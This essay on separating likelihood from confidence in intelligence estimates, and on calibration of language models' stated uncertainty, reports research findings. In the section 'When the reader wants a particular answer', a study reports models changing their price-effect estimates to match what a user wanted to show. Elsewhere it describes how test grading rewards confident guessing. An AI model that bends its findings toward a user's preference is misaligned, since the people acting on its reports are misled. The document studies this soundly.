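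The rule does not stop analysts from leaving out the likelihood. In 2007, a National Intelligence Estimate judged "with high confidence" that Iran would be unable to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, tried three readings of "confidence" in this sentence, and each has a problem. If it means how sure the analysts felt, people feel surer as they gather information even when they are no more often right. If it means likelihood, the estimate already had separate terms for that. If it means something like a pollster's margin of error, the sentence gave no probability for the margin to apply to. The sentence would comply with today's ban on mixing the two ratings, but it would not meet the directive's separate requirement that analysts indicate both.

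### A rating without criteria

In a paper that ODNI (2024) released, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, asked whether agencies should use confidence levels at all. Their information was current to April 2019. They found that agencies rarely used the levels explicitly before the controversy over the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. That estimate used the levels without explaining them. Kent's 1964 article doesn't discuss confidence. In the 1950s, analysts used the term mainly for margins of error around figures such as Soviet economic output.

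Congress passed a law in 2004 that required agencies to express their uncertainty or confidence properly, and the 2007 version of Directive 203 told analysts to give a confidence level and explain it, but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria for each. All put the quality of sources first, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception. Given the same brigade file, one agency could therefore choose "moderate" because the source had a good record and another "low" because State A might be planting reports, without either making a mistake. Analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most products.

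Senior readers complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts preparing the President's Daily Brief to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) extended this rule to all intelligence agencies in 2015. The university's researchers thought the rule had not ended the confusion, and the current directive still gives no criteria for the three confidence levels.

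The researchers described four options for agencies. They could keep the levels and agree on clear criteria, preferably after a trial that was allowed to fail. They could rebuild the concept, which used vocabulary from statistics without the calculations. They could also replace it with another measure, or do nothing. The researchers suspected that the concept itself was at fault, in which case better guidance alone would not help.

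### The compound in Abbottabad

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him several probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team pursuing bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most said about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". James Clapper, who later signed the directive that separates likelihood from confidence, called the figures percentages of confidence.

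Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that Obama should have received one number. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally believable, their average is 69%. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" whose job was to be skeptical, so it deserved less weight. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. They say Obama instead settled on about 50/50, which gave the low estimates too much influence. Kay disputes in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama meant 50/50 as his estimate.

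Averaging is reasonable here because the advisers had probably seen the same intelligence. Morell said they had, and attributed his own caution to the mistaken judgments about Iraq's weapons. Averaging gives badly wrong estimates when analysts know different things. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts start from a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but combining the two pieces of evidence gives 84% if they are independent.

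Bin Laden was in the compound, but one outcome can't show that 95% was the best estimate.

### The case against two ratings

The university's researchers call the two ratings "separate but not separable", and illustrate this with two invented judgments. In the first, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow. In the second, they judge with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. The researchers find the first plausible and the second nonsensical, because analysts with such poor evidence should not be almost certain.

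Combined with what Friedman and Zeckhauser say about ranges, this becomes an argument that a confidence level is useless:

1. Analysts base a likelihood on their evidence and give weak evidence less weight.
2. A confidence level rates the strength of the same evidence.
3. A careful analyst has therefore already allowed for weak evidence when choosing the probability.
4. Someone who has to act on the estimate needs only the probability.
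5. So the confidence level adds nothing, and a reader who marks down a low-confidence estimate counts the same weakness twice.

The brigade example illustrates the first three steps. The estimate fell from 67% to 29% when false reports became five times as common, so lowering it again for "low confidence" would be a mistake.

If one urn of marbles is 40% red and another is 80% red, picking an urn at random and drawing a marble gives a 60% chance of red. A bet on red is then worth the same as it would be with a single urn known to be 60% red, but many people would still pay extra for the known urn. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed why this is inconsistent. People prefer an urn with half red and half black marbles to one with an unknown mix when they bet on red, and also when they bet on black. But the chances of red and black in the unknown urn cannot both be below 50%.

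The fourth step fails when the decision-maker can wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that confidence should describe how far an estimate could move as new information comes in, which they call the estimate's responsiveness. They give three imaginary briefings for Obama, all starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound. The last column adds the standard deviation of the possible changes.

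| Prospects for new information | What analysts may believe in a month | Average | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 70% | 8 points |
| Some | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) | 70% | 20 points |
| Possibly decisive | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) | 70% | 32 points |

The possible later estimates have to average 70%, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should raise it now. But the briefings call for different decisions, since waiting gains little in the first case and might settle the question in the last. A president who hears only the probability can't tell which case applies.

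This reply justifies the second rating only by narrowing its meaning to how much new information could change the estimate. An estimate can rest on thin evidence and still be unlikely to change, if the agencies have exhausted every way of learning more. That was roughly true of Abbottabad by spring 2011. An analyst following the usual guidance might have reported low confidence, which sounds like a reason to wait, even though waiting would have produced little new information.

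It also clarifies the Sylvania example. An estimate of 97% can have at most a 6% chance of later falling to 50% or below, because the possible later estimates must average 97%. If low confidence means that the estimate could easily fall that far, "almost certainly" with "low confidence" is close to a contradiction. If it means that there is little direct evidence, the two can be consistent, as when a doctor is almost certain, without running any tests, that a patient doesn't have a very rare disease.

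Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* that in 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, had no doubt that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons program. But the CIA could not find the program's other parts, so he gave President Bush this judgment with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, partly because his policy of preemption required evidence of an imminent threat. Courts similarly require more than a high probability of guilt to convict.

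Friedman and Zeckhauser would therefore replace the single level with three ratings: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. They tested these on 223 national security professionals at the National War College. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. The probability and the three ratings varied at random, and all four affected the answers. When analysts' views were unlikely to change, support for gathering more information averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale if the analysts agreed and 5.0 if they disagreed. When their views could change substantially, disagreement made almost no difference to that support.

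In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each one in the same three ways. They gave all three ratings the same value only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns across questions. People can evidently tell the three apart without training. Neither experiment tested whether the extra ratings led to better decisions, and a busy official may not want four ratings for every judgment.

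### What machine learning researchers mean by confidence

Machine learning researchers use "confidence" as Clapper did. In most of their papers, a model's confidence is the probability that its answer is correct, which an intelligence analyst would call a likelihood. The "verbal confidence" that Kumaran and colleagues studied is one example.

If an agency buys a tool that prints "confidence: 0.9" beside the brigade estimate and someone copies this into a report as "high confidence", readers will think the evidence is strong, when 0.9 may be only the model's probability that the move will happen. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because "67%" and "not very, I have one source" both answer the question. An analyst needs to ask separately how probable the move is and how well the file supports that figure.

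### Whether models notice the quality of a source

A model that can tell weak evidence from strong should change its estimate less when the evidence is secondhand. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested this with everyday scenes, each followed by a statement that might be true of it. Models estimated the statement's probability from the scene alone and, in separate queries, with one added sentence that made the statement either more or less likely. Half of the queries with an added sentence introduced it with "Here is something else you learned" and half with "Someone said that".

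The experiment tested 15 set-ups, some of which used the same model with different settings, on 120 or 240 scenes each. All 15 moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points when they had "learned" the new sentence. In 13 of them, the effect of hearsay was clearly smaller, by 2 to 9 points. The table shows six of the set-ups.

| Model | Average shift, "learned" | Average shift, "someone said" | Reduction |
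|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 points | 20.0 points | 31% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 points | 15.2 points | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 19.9 points | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 points | 24.2 points | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 points | 18.9 points | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 points | 16.7 points | 5% (not significant) |

Nobody knows how large the reduction should be, because the scenes were labeled only for direction. A small reduction may be sensible, since people who mention everyday facts are usually telling the truth.

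The pattern of the reductions is harder to defend, because a consistent discount for an unreliable source would shrink the shifts in both directions and would reverse them only if the model treated the source as a liar. OLMo 2's average shift fell from 14 points to 5 when the hearsay supported the statement, but stayed at 26 points when it counted against the statement. GPT-6.1 Sol mainly discounted hearsay that counted against the statement. Hearsay also made some estimates move the wrong way more often, with the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 rising from 8% to 12.5% of cases.

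The models also gave five probability estimates for each statement, with a weight for how plausible each estimate was. The spread of the five is a rough measure of how settled the model's judgment is. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the spread averaged 9.2 points before the new sentence, fell to 7.6 after a "learned" one, and was 0.7 points wider when the sentence was hearsay. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several other larger models showed the same pattern, as one would expect if they tracked the strength of the evidence as well as the probability. The locally run versions of OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B did not. These differences are small, and Jhang looked for them only after seeing the main results.

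A test that identifies the source only as "someone" is also easy. An intelligence file might describe a source as a reliable reporter with indirect access and a grudge against the general involved, and a model would have to weigh all three facts.

### When the reader wants a particular answer

Directive 203 also forbids analysts from letting a policy preference influence their judgments, so neither the likelihood nor the confidence should change because a minister hopes for one answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested whether 14 models could meet a similar standard.

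The study used about 14,500 invented records of hospital prices before and after a merger, so the true effect was known. Prices in three of six departments rose by 7% to 10%, and the average rise across all six was 4.17% by the end of the period. A competent but simpler analysis would find about 2%. Each model could run code on the data. In one prompt the user asked the model to determine the effect, in another the user said "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and in a third the user wanted to show that they did not. With repeats and a second version about retail stores, this produced 2,160 responses.

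The strongest models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, were among the most accurate with the neutral prompt. When the user wanted to show no effect, their estimates fell sharply toward zero, although the data had not changed. The researchers measured this for each department as

$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{neutral estimate} - \text{estimate under pressure}}{\text{neutral estimate}}$$

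and averaged the results. They found that more accurate models tended to comply more. One possible reason is that a model good at working out which analysis suits the data is also good at working out what the user wants, and training on people's preferences may reward it for supplying that.

The formula may exaggerate the trade-off. A drop of one percentage point halves an accurate 2% estimate but cuts an inaccurate 10% estimate by only a tenth, so accurate models can look more compliant even when the absolute change is the same. The researchers also recorded "no effect" as zero, even though a model might have found a small rise and called it statistically insignificant. But the strongest models' combined scores for method and accuracy also dropped the most under pressure. The formula can't explain that drop, although those models also started with the highest scores and so had more room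 to decline.

One could also object that "I want to show" is a request for advocacy and that the models simply followed it. Allen and Peterson answer that a model could present the findings favorably without changing the estimate. Even if the objection is right, a staff officer who types "show that State A is preparing to attack" might receive a higher probability than the file supports, and the minister who reads the estimate would not see the prompt. An office could detect some of these distortions by running the same file with a neutral request and with requests for each answer, then comparing the results.

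### Asking for a range

Models could express both judgments at once by giving a range of probabilities. The tested coin would get 50%, and the stranger's coin perhaps 10–90%. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) develops prompts for this. It uses what a model writes to separately measure the model's uncertainty about which answer is right and its uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The paper reports that standard methods fail systematically when a question is ambiguous, when a model has to learn from examples in its prompt, and when a model assesses its own answers. It also reports that its own methods describe the model's uncertainty more faithfully.

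A range has drawbacks for an intelligence report. It recombines likelihood and confidence in one expression, which ODNI's rule was meant to prevent, and a reader who has to act immediately can use only its middle. It is also harder to score than a single probability.

The way a model produces its estimates can also distort the result. When Jhang averaged the five weighted estimates instead of asking for one number, Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded to new evidence about as strongly as before, but OLMo 2's average shift fell from 20 points to about 6. A small model's range might therefore look suitably cautious only because the model had stopped responding to the evidence.

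Responsiveness is easier to test. An analyst could give a model the first report on the brigades and ask for its current estimate, its estimate if a second source confirms the report or stays silent, and the chance of each outcome. The analyst would then supply the second report and check whether the model's estimate changed as much as it had predicted. Some errors would show up before the second report. A model that puts the chance of the move at 67% now, but at 94% after a confirmation and 75% after silence, is inconsistent, because its current estimate should be a weighted average of the other two and so fall between them.

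## Why models sound surer than they should, and how readers respond

A model can give a reasonable probability when asked for one and still write prose that sounds surer than that probability justifies. Claude Sonnet 5's stated probabilities were off by only about 5 points in the trivia test, but when an analyst asks for a draft, most of the sentences give no numerical probability. Researchers attribute overstated wording to the text models learn from, training on people's preferences, and tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

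### Plain statements in the training text

People mostly write about what they know. An obituary gives a date of birth without hedging because the family supplied it, and a reference book leaves out the dates its editors could not find. A model trained on such text learns to state birthdays without hedging, and it may do the same for people whose birthdays it never saw. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

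The researchers also estimate how often this should happen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in the training text. Alan Turing found that the share of observations in a sample that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, notes that a finished model could avoid these errors by declining to answer.

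The 20% figure applies to a model whose token probabilities are well calibrated. A model with no information about someone's birthday would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. But the software then picks one date and prints it as a plain statement, so the reader never sees the uncertainty. To convey it, the model would have to write "I don't know" or something as unnatural as Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

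Training text contains phrases like "I don't know", but they describe the writers' ignorance, not the model's. It is plausible that models sound assertive because their training text does, but the evidence is indirect. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors will occur, but they do not show that assertive text makes models sound assertive. Researchers could test this directly by training two models on the same facts, one from hedged text and one from plain statements, and comparing how they write.

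### Rewards for sounding sure

The argument that preference training worsens calibration starts with two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 and that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare the model's token probabilities for options A to D in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning and less well afterward.

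The measure that pre-training optimizes explains the good start. Take all the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold, and call this group $A$. Let $\hat{p}(A)$ be the total probability the model gives them and $p(A)$ their true share of the text it learns from. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in the group by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything still adds up to 1. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error, then

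$$\left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

If the model gives the group 70% when its true share is 60%, lowering $s$ slightly would reduce the training error. Training can keep reducing the error this way until the two shares are equal. Nothing in a reward for pleasing answers pulls the probabilities back toward the true frequencies.

The charts cover a single model, now long out of date, and show token probabilities rather than wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closer to studying wording by asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B, before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the models used much of the scale before this training but gave mostly high ratings after it.

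Leng and colleagues suspected that the overconfidence came from the reward model, the program that scores responses during this training. They added made-up confidence ratings to a standard set of better and worse responses. Reward models consistently scored a response higher when it was marked 7 to 10 than when the same response was marked 0 to 3, even if the response was bad. When the worse response had the high rating and the better one the low rating, reward models scored the worse one higher much more often than they had without ratings. Retraining a reward model to remove this bias reduced the calibration error of the language model trained with it, which suggests that the bias contributed to the overconfidence.

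It is less clear how the reward models acquired the bias. The usual explanation is that people comparing responses often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats it from earlier work. But Leng and colleagues note that the usual comparison data rarely include explicit confidence ratings, so the models cannot have learned directly from people to score a 9 above a 3. They may have learned to favor a confident tone and applied this to numbers, or they may treat any high number as a sign of quality. The experiment also does not show whether they would score "almost certainly" above "likely" in the brigade estimate, but it could easily be adapted to test this.

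### Tests that pay for a guess

Kalai and colleagues put most of the blame on grading. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and takes away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. Answering therefore pays only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the expected score for two levels of confidence. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

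| Answering pays above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The top row describes an ordinary test, on which guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a grader rates responses from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a made-up answer could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

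*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up published in *Nature* in 2026, shows how ranking models by accuracy can favor one that guesses more. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, so the older model would rank first. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer 63.2%. With a 1-point penalty per error, o4-mini would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When the prompt told both models to answer everything, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. The two models could answer about the same number of questions correctly and differed mainly in how readily they guessed.

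The same paper tests a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they do not. The prompts in the table included no information about how the test was scored.

| Model | Share right | Share right with safeguard | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 1 and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
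| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy score but improved its score when errors were penalized, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much it affected any particular model. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimize for test scores at every stage, from choosing data to choosing which version to release. That is probably true, but a developer can resist the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined to answer most of these questions and scored lower than its predecessor.

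The argument is also a better explanation of why models guess than of why they word their guesses confidently, because a grader who marks only the answer ignores any hedge attached to it. If models drop hedges, preference training is a more likely reason.

Abstaining is also rarely the right choice in an intelligence estimate. A model that is 30% sure of a birthday should abstain, but if it puts the chance that State A will attack at about 30%, it should tell the reader so. In Kent's system, the closest thing to "I don't know" was "possible".

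### Does the wording match the model's own uncertainty?

Whatever the cause, researchers can measure overstatement by comparing a model's words with its own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned faithful expression into a score. They split a response into separate claims. For claim $i$, the decisiveness $d_i$ is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone, and the confidence $c_i$ is the share of 20 repeated answers that do not contradict it. For a response with $n$ claims,

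$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

Suppose again that the brigades move in 52 of 100 drafts, so the model's confidence in a move is 0.52. "State A will move two brigades" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.52. If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, "State A will likely move two brigades" scores 0.82. "There is a roughly even chance" scores 0.98. None of these scores depends on what State A does afterward.

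Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. They averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, because a model that is usually sure could otherwise do well by always sounding sure. By this measure, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged, although even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 confidence on the harder set.

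Telling the models to hedge when they were unsure helped a little, but the hedges only weakly followed the models' confidence. GPT-4 reached 0.63 and Gemini Ultra 0.70, both on the harder questions. A model that described every claim as a coin flip would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than either model, without distinguishing doubtful claims from the rest.

The measurement is imperfect because another language model judged how decisive each sentence sounded. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) checked the judging method against human ratings of 300 hedged answers. The original method's scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21, while a revised method reached 0.67. Noise in the judge's scores may therefore explain some of the weak link between hedges and confidence in the 2024 results. The finding that models did not hedge without an instruction is more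 reliable, because detecting a hedge takes little judgment.

Using the better method, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found that they still largely failed to express their uncertainty faithfully. General instructions to express uncertainty helped a little. Some methods that improve calibration made the wording less faithful. The two aims can conflict. A model might give the same answer to a question every time, even though answers to such questions are right only 70% of the time. Its wording would then have to express certainty to be faithful but say "likely" to be calibrated, and a reader who has to act on the answer would want "likely".

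Models probably have the information they need to avoid sounding too sure, since Kumaran and colleagues found an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3. They may make little use of such a signal in their ordinary prose.

### Models that reason before they answer

The best evidence that models can be better calibrated comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six of them with non-reasoning versions built on the same underlying models, each with about 32 billion parameters. Every model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

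The table shows calibration error in percentage points for three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions.

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | TriviaQA: ordinary | TriviaQA: reasoning | NonambigQA: ordinary | NonambigQA: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 12.9 | 4.2 | 29.7 | 19.5 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 24.6 | 20.9 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 13.0 | 10.4 | 30.2 | 28.8 |

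Greater knowledge does not fully explain why reasoning models were better calibrated. The reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% of the NonambigQA questions correctly, compared with 64% for the non-reasoning GLM-4, but GLM-Z1's confidence was closer to its accuracy. On TriviaQA, the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 gave a confidence of around 85% or 95% for more than four-fifths of the questions. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, and above 60% its confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly.

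Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploring alternatives and backtracking. They interrupted one model at successive points in its reasoning about an Athenian statesman and asked for its answer and confidence. It correctly answered Cleisthenes every time. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Across many questions, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and removing the alternatives and second thoughts from the text made calibration worse. Telling a model to reason about its confidence helped much less than letting it reason about the question.

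Up to six of the 36 comparisons behind the count of 33 are in doubt, because the paper prints identical figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its reasoning mode on all six sets of questions. They are different models, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Considerable overconfidence also remains. Errors on NonambigQA were 20 to 29 points, and R1-Distill-Qwen rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

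Tao and colleagues also found fewer highly overconfident answers when models reasoned step by step, and GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, declined questions that o4-mini would have guessed at. But the *Nature* paper's four larger models were reasoning models too, and they stayed overconfident even when the prompt explained the scoring. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give were right. A model that refused every question would have scored higher. With a penalty of 9, all four were again below zero, so fewer than 90% were right.

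Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level, while the penalty test required models to act on their confidence by staying silent. Writing an estimate is closer to the second task, since nobody prompts the model to consider its confidence before each sentence. Reasoning models often write "maybe" and "I think" in their chains of thought, but an analyst who reads only the finished draft sees those words only if the model carries them over.

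### What readers infer from a fluent answer

Overstated wording would do little harm if readers discounted it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) tested whether they do. Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and its explanations, then judged how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. The model's internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants did.

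In the experiment, longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This matters for intelligence drafts because a model can easily lengthen an explanation. "State A will likely move two brigades" may seem better founded after three paragraphs on State A's railways, even if the only evidence of an order is one human source. A longer text can also contain better reasons, and a reader should give those some weight.

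When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgments became more accurate. Readers had been relying on wording that was a poor guide to the model's confidence. The experiment used questions with known answers, so it does not show how a minister would read a forecast.

### How British officials reacted to AI intelligence

Senior officials may be warier than the public. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the government, commissioned the work with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Between June 2023 and January 2024 the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other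 officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using results from a fictional AI classifier.

The officials wanted strong assurance of a system's performance and security before basing a decision on it. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were also more willing to trust an AI result when a non-AI source whose reasoning they could follow supported it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly, and participants repeatedly said that decision-makers would need to understand the basics of AI.

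The officials' caution does not necessarily contradict Steyvers and colleagues' results, because the two studies measured different things. The officials knew that they were discussing AI and that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how the officials behaved. The officials discussed what would make them trust a system, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants judged one answer after another. A person can distrust AI in general and still find a particular well-written paragraph convincing. The exercise also used a classifier, which sorts items into categories, so it provides little evidence of how officials react to a language model's prose.

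Wariness helps only if the reader knows that a model was involved. Hughes and colleagues recommend guidance on when a report should disclose this, with standard terms for the limitations of AI. They say the office that writes the assessment, rather than the minister who reads it, should evaluate the model's error rates. They want the final report to be understandable to people without technical training, with details available on request. They also suggest that an expert give officials a short briefing before major decisions.

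The corroboration that the officials valued adds almost nothing when a model's estimate and an analyst's report both rest on the same human source, however independent they look. The researchers also warn of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. An AI-assisted report that predicts an imminent attack may keep influencing decision-makers after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower.

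Even less evidence exists about how analysts react to a model's uncertainty. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes a study designed at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The researchers planned to interview analysts about uncertainty in their own work and have them assess model outputs that express uncertainty. They had not yet conducted the study when the paper appeared in July 2025, so the paper reports no results.

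Their review of earlier research describes an experiment in which people lost less trust in an AI system after it failed if it had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand. It also cites work suggesting that users benefit more from learning why a system is uncertain than from learning only that it is. For the brigade estimate, "likely, but this rests on one source who has not reported before" should therefore help more than "likely" with a warning that AI can make mistakes. Certification raised trust among novices but could lower it among experts who saw it as marketing, which may be a problem for Hughes and colleagues' proposal to accredit AI systems for intelligence work.

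### Analysts under pressure to be quick and clear

Some practitioners worry more about the software around the model than about the model itself. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms change how analysts form judgments. The essay appeared in September 2026 in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA journal that published Kent's article. Edmondson argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable output can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply and to avoid claiming more than they know. This effect is unintended and rarely causes an immediate error.

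Edmondson's argument resembles Kalai and colleagues' account of grading. A test that counts only right answers favors models that guess, and a workplace that values quick, readable reports may favor analysts who leave out caveats. If both explanations are right, an analyst who is supposed to tone down a model's fluent but overconfident draft has reasons to leave it alone. Edmondson is making a professional's argument and does not measure the effect, and Kent complained about careless estimative language long before digital platforms existed.

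Such omissions are harmful under the delegation that Martin describes in the same journal, because decision-makers have little besides the wording from which to judge how firm a conclusion is. An analyst who passes on a model's draft without reading the file behind it is in much the same position as the minister, and may trust a "likely" that the model produced for no particular reason.

Edmondson recommends that analysts explicitly choose a posture, the stance they take toward a problem, before failures spread. Since the harm seldom appears as a single obvious mistake, an office would need records to detect it. It could compare estimates from before and after it adopted a drafting tool, counting how often "very likely" or "almost certainly" appears and how often those judgments prove true.

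## Ways to make a model's probability words match its accuracy

Suppose an office finds that the events a model calls "very likely" happen only 70% of the time. The office can stop letting the model choose the word, change the number attached to the word, or train the model to write differently. It can also leave the model unchanged and try to catch bad wording before a draft reaches a reader.

### Asking for a number and looking up the word

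The cheapest method is to have the model supply a number and let ordinary software choose the word. For the brigade estimate, it would work like this:

1. An analyst turns the judgment into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will State A move at least two brigades to its border with State B within 30 days?"
2. The model reads the file, writes out its reasoning and states a probability.
3. In a separate query, the model states the probability that the brigades will not move. The two figures should add up to about 100%.
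4. The office corrects the figure if the model's record shows a consistent bias.
5. Software looks up the result on the US scale and inserts the word.

The table shows the words for the probabilities worked out earlier, assuming the model reasons correctly.

| What the file contains | Probability | Word |
|---|---|---|
| One report from an honest source | 67% | likely |
| A matching report from a second, independent source | 94% | very likely |
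| One report, and silence from the second source | 31% | unlikely |
| One report, when State A often plants false ones | 29% | unlikely |

For the correction in step 4, the office could use the formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian forecasts. They needed an exponent above 1 because the analysts were underconfident, so an overconfident model needs one below 1. An exponent of 0.5 would turn 67% into 59%, which is still "likely". It would turn 94% into just under 80%, changing "very likely" to "likely". The office also needs a rule for figures that the US scale doesn't clearly assign to one term, such as exactly 80%.

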